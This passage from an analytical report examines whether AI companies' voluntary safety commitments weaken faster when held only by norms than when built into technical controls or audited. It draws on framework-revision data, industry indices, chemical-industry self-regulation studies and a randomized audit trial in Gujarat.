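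Undetected failures are a bigger problem. The next table assumes that the researchers found every failure of norm-held commitments but only some failures of built-in controls.

| Share of built-in failures detected (invented) | Actual built-in failures | Rate per year | Half-life | Norm-held rate compared with built-in rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2 | 0.05 | 13.9 years | 4 times as high |
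| One half | 4 | 0.10 | 6.9 years | Twice as high |
| One quarter | 8 | 0.20 | 3.5 years | The same |
| One eighth | 16 | 0.40 | 1.7 years | Half as high |

The fourfold gap disappears if outsiders are four times as likely to notice the failure of a norm-held commitment as the failure of a built-in one. That is a modest difference, given that anyone can compare two versions of a policy but almost nobody outside a company can see its access lists.

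### A rough rate for framework texts

No published dataset gives separate failure rates for commitments that are built into systems, audited, or held by norms, but Zhu's silent revision study, which traced twelve revisions at seven companies, allows a rough estimate for framework texts as a whole. Multiplying the number of commitments in each older text by the time until it was replaced, then adding the results, gives about 420 commitment-years. Zhu counted 230 weakenings, so the weakening rate r is about 0.55 a year and the half-life is about 15 months.

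The rate varies widely between revisions. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy was in force for nine months before version 3.0 replaced it, and its commitments weakened at a rate of about 1.04 a year. For the first version of Meta's framework, the rate was about 0.19 a year.

The half-life estimate of 15 months is too pessimistic because it includes only periods that ended in a revision. Five of the twelve companies with a framework had never issued a second version, and OpenAI's current text had been in force since April 2025. Assuming the omitted texts add 500 commitment-years with no weakenings, the half-life would be about 2.8 years.

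Either figure suggests that a typical sentence in a safety framework is unlikely to keep its full force for long. Neither compares norm-held commitments with other kinds, since frameworks also include promises about filters, security controls and board approval. The estimate covers only weakenings of the text, so it misses lapses.

### Zhu's governance and security categories

Zhu sorts commitments by subject, and two of the categories seem to allow a comparison between norm-held and technical commitments. Governance commitments, which cover who decides and who oversees, often rest on norms, while security commitments are more often technical. On Zhu's strict measure, companies' own accounts failed to clearly identify 78 percent of material changes to governance commitments and 55 percent of changes to security commitments.

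These figures measure how visible the changes were, not how often companies weakened their commitments. A company could announce every cut to its security promises and score 0 percent, or strengthen its governance promises without announcing the changes and score 100 percent.

The difference in visibility is uncertain. The 95 percent intervals run from 66 to 86 percent for governance and from 38 to 72 percent for security, so they overlap. A simple test that treated every change as independent would put the difference close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. But the changes aren't independent, and governance and security are only one of 36 possible pairs among Zhu's nine categories. Zhu tests none of these differences and draws no conclusion from them.

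Mitigation and deployment measures, which include many of the filters and other safeguards built into products, undercut the idea that technical promises change more openly. The rate for this category was 71 percent, closer to the rate for governance than to the rate for security.

Zhu's paper doesn't give the share of changes in each category that were weakenings, but this should be easy to calculate from the released coding sheet, which a script uses to produce all the tables. Calculating a rate of weakening would also require the number of commitments in each category and how long each was in force. Comparing norm-held commitments with the rest would then require re-sorting them by what holds them in place, because a security promise can describe either an automatic barrier or a habit.

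### Evidence on the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Jennifer Wang and three co-authors, scores the conduct of the sixteen companies that had joined the 2023 commitments by the end of 2024, including Apple, which joined that July. The rubric divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each a verbatim excerpt from the text. For each indicator, a company earned a point if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 contained enough evidence of compliance. Leaks, news reports and outside analysis did not count.

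The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13.3 percent. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, compared with 44.6 percent for the eight that joined in September. Scores also varied widely between commitments:

| Commitment | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92.2% | 83.9% among the eight companies whose models produce audio or images |
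| Sharing information about risks | About 53% | All sixteen had joined a forum; only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share with the government |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34.4% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Securing model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero, and none scored above 66.7% |

The paper gives the average score for weight security as 17 percent in its abstract and 22.9 percent in its results section. Only the lower figure fits the other results. If eleven of sixteen companies scored zero and the other five scored at most 66.7 percent, the average could not exceed 20.8 percent.

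The two commitments that depend most on technical controls, content marking and weight security, are at opposite ends of the table, so the scores don't follow the division between built-in controls and norms. This is partly because the rubric measures disclosure. A company gains by telling people that it marks its images, but describing its defences in detail could help a thief. Eleven companies scored zero for weight security because they published too little, which doesn't show that they left their weights unprotected. The score for content marking is also inflated, because companies that produce no audio or images passed automatically.

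Companies widely kept some commitments that no technical control enforces. All sixteen of them reported what their models can do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. A company that wants to sell a model has to describe its abilities anyway. By contrast, only Anthropic showed that it had a programme to detect insider threats.

These scores describe a single date, so they can't show whether anything weakened. But the White House text would suit a repeat study, because no company can rewrite a joint statement on its own. If researchers applied the same 30 indicators to evidence from a later year, any lost points would suggest either lapses or less disclosure. They would also have to consider whether some commitments had expired, because the companies intended to follow them only until regulations covering the same issues came into force. A company could argue that laws such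 as SB 53 have already ended some of them.

### Grades before and after the retreat on pausing

The Future of Life Institute grades companies about twice a year, so its index is more useful for spotting change. The summer 2026 edition covered six areas, using evidence up to 3 June. Its reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for retreating from their pledges to pause, and one judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

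The grades hardly reflect this. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave Anthropic 2.67 on a scale that runs to 4.3, and the summer edition that followed gave it 2.66. OpenAI went from 2.31 to 2.28 and Google DeepMind from 2.08 to 2.01, while Meta rose from 1.10 to 1.32. The largest falls were at xAI, from 1.17 to 0.65, and DeepSeek, from 1.02 to 0.47, though DeepSeek had no framework to weaken.

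Eight companies appear in both editions. The table counts how many of their grades moved in each area.

| Area | What it mostly covers | Rose | Unchanged | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | Tests that companies and outsiders carried out | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Current Harms | Safety test results, safeguards and incidents | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Safety Frameworks | The published frameworks | 3 | 3 | 2 |
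| Existential Safety | Research and plans for controlling future AI | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Governance and Accountability | Company structure and whistleblowing | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Information Sharing | Disclosure and policy engagement | 2 | 0 | 6 |

The grades give mixed evidence on whether norm-held commitments weaken faster. Most Governance grades fell, while more Current Harms grades rose than fell, which supports the claim. But the written frameworks, which contain the pause promises, did slightly better on balance. Anthropic's framework grade rose from C+ to B− after it had dropped its general promise to pause. Because the reviewers also gave it credit for detailed thresholds and outside reviews of its risk reports, a combined grade can rise even when a company removes the promise that mattered most in a crisis.

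Changes in the index may account for some of the movement. The institute added two indicators, both under Current Harms, and one reviewer. Reviewers weight the evidence as they see fit. xAI did not return the company survey, which may have left the reviewers with less evidence in its favour. The institute acknowledges that it can't assess one of the main built-in controls, the protection of model weights, because companies rarely disclose how well they protect them.

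Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, which came last, objected that the method penalises companies that publish their weights and leave safety controls to their customers. Neither point affects the finding on pause pledges, which anyone can check against the texts.

### A transparency score that rose and then fell

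*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) provides a longer series. It scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their data, models and products.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

The 2025 edition lists six companies whose scores have fallen since 2024: Mistral by 37 points, Meta by 29, OpenAI by 14, Google by 6, Anthropic by 5 and Amazon by 2. Much of this voluntary disclosure rests only on norms, so the drop looks like the decay expected if the claim is true.

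However, the index became harder to score well on in 2025. Of its 100 indicators, 55 were new and only 9 were unchanged, and the researchers made several others stricter. Fourteen companies submitted their own reports in 2024, but only seven did so in 2025. For the other six, including Anthropic and Mistral, the researchers collected the information themselves. A company's effort can also change its score. In 2025 companies could respond to their initial scores, and these exchanges raised the final scores by an average of 9.7 points, which is more than the scores of Google, Anthropic or Amazon fell.

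Some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, disclosed the compute, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Comparing only the nine unchanged indicators would be the fairest way to measure how much companies reduced their disclosures.

Wan and colleagues attribute much of the seven-month rise from 37 to 58 to information that companies published for the first time in reports for the index. A half-life assumes that commitments only fail, but norm-held practices can also recover when someone publicly asks for them and compares companies' answers. The index is still an indirect test, because most of these companies never promised to disclose everything it scores.

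### Other reasons for the apparent pattern

Even a clear gap in failure rates wouldn't prove that norms were the cause, because companies don't assign promises to mechanisms at random. They are more likely to build a control for a promise that is easy to keep, such as watermarking, than for a hard one, such as a long pause. If companies build the easy promises into systems and leave the hard ones to norms, norm-held promises will fail more often even if the mechanism makes no difference. The competitive pressure described in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* applies to any burdensome safeguard, including a filter that annoys customers.

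Selection can also happen later. A company that intends to keep a promise may eventually automate it, which removes one of the stronger promises from the norm-held group. The group then looks weaker on average, although none of the remaining promises has changed.

Differences in what outsiders can see bias the comparison in the same direction. Because both versions of the frameworks were public, Stelling and colleagues could see that some commitments had weakened without clear justification. Outsiders have no equivalent record of filter settings or access permissions. They also could not have counted the times that Anthropic and OpenAI accidentally exposed models' reasoning to grading software before the companies disclosed them.

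It is also unclear what counts as a failure of a built-in commitment, because a filter can keep running while the company narrows what it blocks. Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, which weakened the text of the commitment. In August 2026 it loosened its biology filter, which may have weakened the protection or just made the filter more accurate, depending on how many dangerous requests now get through. A researcher who counts only controls that someone switched off will overestimate how durable built-in commitments are.

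A commitment's age could also matter. Anthropic's promise to pause, for example, was older than its ASL-3 safeguards. Older promises have had more time to fail and may have been drafted less well. Dividing failures by commitment-years corrects for the extra time but not for the drafting.

The original claim remains plausible despite these explanations. If an engineer needs weeks to dismantle a control but a manager can edit a written commitment in minutes, the written commitment should weaken more easily under the same pressure. The available data can't separate this effect from the others.

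### What comparison would settle it

The best test would follow the same promise at the same company before and after the company built a control for it. The burden of keeping the promise and the company's culture would both stay roughly constant. Researchers would also need to detect failures equally well in both periods.

OpenAI's rule against grading a model's reasoning, which staff used to follow from habit, comes close to meeting these conditions because the company can run its new detection software on past training runs. It could then publish the share of runs that broke the rule before and after it introduced the automatic check, using the same detector for both periods. Staff may also have become more careful out of embarrassment, so the comparison should include a company that learned of the problem at the same time but did not automate its check.

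Researchers could study the effect of outside checks using the annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028. They could record how often large developers break or weaken particular promises now, then see whether the rate falls once the audits begin. Smaller developers that the law doesn't cover would be a comparison, though an imperfect one because they face different pressures.

Where no promise moves between categories in this way, researchers could compare norm-held and built-in promises that are about equally burdensome to keep. They would have to test the built-in ones, for example by repeating last year's attacks on this year's filters and asking an auditor to try to access the model weights without approval.

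If norm-held promises fail at a rate of 0.20 a year and built-in ones at 0.05, such a study would need roughly 80 commitment-years of each kind, such as 40 promises observed for two years, to have an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result. If the rates were 0.20 and 0.10, it would need about 230 commitment-years of each. These figures assume that failures are independent, but they often aren't, because a company may weaken dozens of promises in one revision. Of the 230 weakenings that Zhu counted, 56 came from Anthropic's version 3.0.

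The auditors that six companies agreed to hire by the end of December 2026 could start collecting this information. To do so, they would have to check the same list of promises every year, including any that a company had deleted from its framework, and publish the number of failures.

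## What older industries show about self-policed and audited promises

Nobody has yet compared AI companies that face outside audits with similar companies that don't. Researchers have made such comparisons in older industries, mostly by tracking pollution from factories. The closest parallel to the AI companies' promises is Responsible Care, a code of conduct that the American chemical industry's trade association adopted in the late 1980s.

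### Responsible Care without penalties

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the chemical industry's reputation. The trade association responded by requiring every member to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. Members had to keep reducing their waste, for example, but chose their own targets. Each company graded its own progress once a year. The association could expel a member for ignoring the codes but had never done so.

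*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with the rest of the industry between 1987 and 1996, using data on about 3,600 plants owned by some 1,500 firms. For each plant, it compared total reported releases of 246 toxic chemicals, weighted by toxicity, with what a plant of that size and type would normally release.

Firms that polluted more than was typical for their sector were more likely to be members. King and Lenox suggest that membership could act as a "smoke screen", because outsiders who couldn't measure performance had trouble telling good members from bad ones.

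Firms did not clean up faster after joining Responsible Care. Once the programme began, the average yearly cut in a firm's emissions grew by about 11 percentage points among non-members but by less than 2 points among members. The industry's total emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so the programme might have looked like a success without a comparison group.

The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, members' slower improvement relative to their sectors was no longer statistically significant. That test depends mostly on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier.

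The evidence on accidents is more favourable. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covered 2,963 chemical plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that Responsible Care cut the likelihood of accidents by 69 percent, or about three accidents a year per 100 plants. The size of the effect is very uncertain, because a second method, matching members with similar non-members, gave a reduction less than a quarter as large. The same two researchers found that the programme made pollution worse, according to a literature review by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado.

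One possible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own staff, while toxic emissions mostly harm the neighbours. If so, a promise without penalties works best where breaking it would hurt the company anyway. An AI developer would then be more likely to keep a promise to prevent the theft of its model weights than a promise to prevent misuse that harms strangers.

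### Outside certification from 2005

In 2005 the association introduced certification by independent auditors, which every member had to complete by the end of 2007. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' emissions before and after the change with those of other chemical plants. It covered 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities, though accidents are rare enough that a study of this size could miss a modest improvement.

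According to an early draft of the emissions study, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado's *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2013), the auditors checked that a company had a system for setting environmental goals and assessing its progress. They did not require any particular level of emissions, so a heavily polluting plant could pass if its system was in order. AI companies' SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certificates have the same limitation.

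Certification also arrived late. By 2002, laws and regulations covered 75 percent of the original Responsible Care activities, up from 13 percent in 1988. Non-members had to obey those laws too, so certification had less room to make a difference. A weakness of the draft is that Vidovic and colleagues had no membership records for 2002 to 2004 and had to assume that firms listed both before and after had stayed in. They also saw hints of a benefit in 2009 and 2010, so certification may have worked slowly.

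Studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, suggest the opposite. In *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets*, Michael Toffel used data on thousands of American factories and found that the standard attracted cleaner companies and that adopting it led to further improvement. The difference is puzzling because Responsible Care modelled its certification on ISO 14001. However, companies chose to seek ISO certification, whereas the chemical association required all its members to be certified, including those that had joined to hide poor performance. Toffel tried to separate the effect of certification from the kind of company that seeks it, but no statistical method can fully do this when companies choose whether to be certified.

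Even ISO certificates can hide big differences in how far firms comply with the standards. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, found that certified firms in China chose their level of compliance based partly on how closely customers monitored them and what penalties they expected from those customers.

The wider evidence on certification is thin. *The Evidence Base for Environmental and Socioeconomic Impacts of “Sustainable” Certification*, a review published by the American research institute Resources for the Future, identified 37 relevant studies of labels for sustainably produced goods and services. Only 14 used methods likely to give credible results, and 6 of those found a benefit.

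### When companies follow through

Some companies keep their promises to police themselves. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied when this is likely, using a sample of American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. Those that had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions were also more likely to keep it.

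These two results are consistent if companies that volunteer mean what they promise, companies that sign under threat do the minimum, and regular inspections keep both from neglecting their promises over time. But regulators don't choose at random which facilities to inspect or threaten. They may threaten the ones that were already least likely to improve, which would make threats look less useful than they are.

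Facilities with a poor record of compliance were significantly less likely to follow through, which suggests that a voluntary code may not reform the worst companies. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace enforcement backed by penalties.

In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, an article for the Tuck School of Business, Andrew King argues that effective programmes draw on pressure from outside groups or the threat of government regulation, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance. The nuclear power industry had both outside pressure and third-party checks. Its Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspected members' plants and twice gave its findings to the government regulator, which ordered one shutdown.

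### The Gujarat audit trial

In all of these studies, companies or regulators decided who joined, who sought a certificate and whom to watch, which could bias the results. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) avoided this problem in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* by randomly assigning factories in the Indian state of Gujarat to two auditing systems. They ran the trial with the state's pollution regulator in 2009 and 2010.

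Gujarat had required audits of its more polluting factories since 1996. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the regulator. A proper audit cost about 40,000 rupees, but factories paid about 24,000 on average. Many auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements.

The trial covered 473 factories around the state's two largest cities. Of these, 240 kept the old system and 233 moved to a new one with four changes:

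- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20 percent of the readings on unannounced visits, typically within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the rest earned 35,000 or 40,000.

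Towards the end of the trial, the engineers also repeated readings at some factories under the old system. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports under each system with the engineers' readings from the same place soon afterwards.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution. The engineers found that 59 percent did. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just under the limit.

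| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings that auditors placed just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Readings in that range when engineers measured | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Average under-reporting, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

Some of the gap under the old system could reflect real differences in pollution, because factories knew when the auditor was coming and could run cleaner that day. But that alone would not explain why so many readings landed just below the limit, or why audits sold for less than they cost to carry out.

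Fifteen of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems in the second year, and they reported higher pollution at factories in the new system than at those in the old one. The difference was therefore not just a result of the new system attracting more honest people. The firms' incentives had changed, since a factory could no longer drop an auditor who gave it a bad report.

Factories under the new system responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions and found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at these factories than at those under the old system. Water pollution accounted for most of the fall, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system enlarged the gap, and capping the top 1 percent of readings reduced the estimated effect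 to 0.11 standard deviations.

The reductions seem to have come almost entirely from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be chance. The likely explanation is that the regulator rarely took severe action over small violations. When its own inspectors found pollution slightly above the limit, it threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 percent of cases, compared with over 70 percent when pollution was more than ten times the limit.

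The new audits raised the chance of detection (p in the enforcement model) for every factory, but emissions fell mainly where the sanction (S) was also large, as the model predicts. This is the best evidence here that honest audits change behaviour when someone acts on them, and that they may change little otherwise.

The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but every auditor in the new system became eligible at once, so there was no separate control group for it. The trial also lasted only two years, and with more time auditors might have learned to collude with the engineers who checked them.

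### What AI auditors could copy

The AI companies that agreed in September 2026 to hire auditors will choose their own, as factories did under Gujarat's old system. J-PAL, the research network Duflo co-founded, judges in *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* that adapted versions of the reforms would probably work in other sectors, but Duflo and her colleagues caution that their results may not apply elsewhere.

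A common fund would be the easiest reform to copy. Random assignment is harder because few evaluators can test a frontier model well, and each needs time to learn a company's systems. For complex work like this, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for more than a year.

Repeat checks would work best if auditors reported many separate results instead of one overall opinion. If an auditor falsifies ten results and a second team has a 20 percent chance of repeating each one, the team has about an 89 percent chance of repeating at least one false result, compared with 20 percent for a single false opinion. The company would also have to preserve the exact model and safeguards that the first auditor tested, or it could blame any disagreement on an update.

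Researchers could also look for scores clustered just below a limit, as in Gujarat. Such a cluster across many models would be suspicious, though a single score just inside a limit, such as Grok 4.1 Thinking's on the MASK test, proves nothing. This check works only where companies publish numerical limits.

### Where the comparison fails

Frontier AI has too few developers for a trial like Gujarat's. If three of the accord's six signatories received randomly assigned auditors and the other three chose their own, there would be only 20 ways to divide the companies. Even if all three in the first group did better than all three in the second, luck alone would produce that result one time in 20. Researchers could instead randomise individual safeguards or tests within each company, but they would learn less about how a whole company responds to an honest auditor.

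King and Lenox note that the nuclear programme had even fewer members than Responsible Care, which may have helped it succeed. But regulation also shielded those power companies from much of the competition that AI developers face, and a government regulator backed the programme.

AI also has no agreed measure of harm. In Gujarat, two people with the same equipment could measure emissions from the same chimney and compare the result with a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, but SecureBio and OpenAI may not have agreed on which biology requests a model should refuse. The catastrophes that safety frameworks address are also so rare that years without one are little evidence of who is being careful. King and Lenox had a milder version of this problem, and studied routine emissions because accidents were too infrequent to be informative.

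The chemical studies could follow the same substances for a decade, but Anthropic released three versions of Claude Fable between June and November 2026, so an audit of the first would soon have been partly out of date. A filter that keeps stopping the same share of attacks may also protect people less over time, because the answers that get through come from a more capable model.

The most important difference is who sets the standard. Gujarat's factories could not change the pollution standard, so those facing honest auditors and harsh penalties had good reason to clean up. An AI company facing a stricter audit can instead rewrite much of the standard it is audited against.
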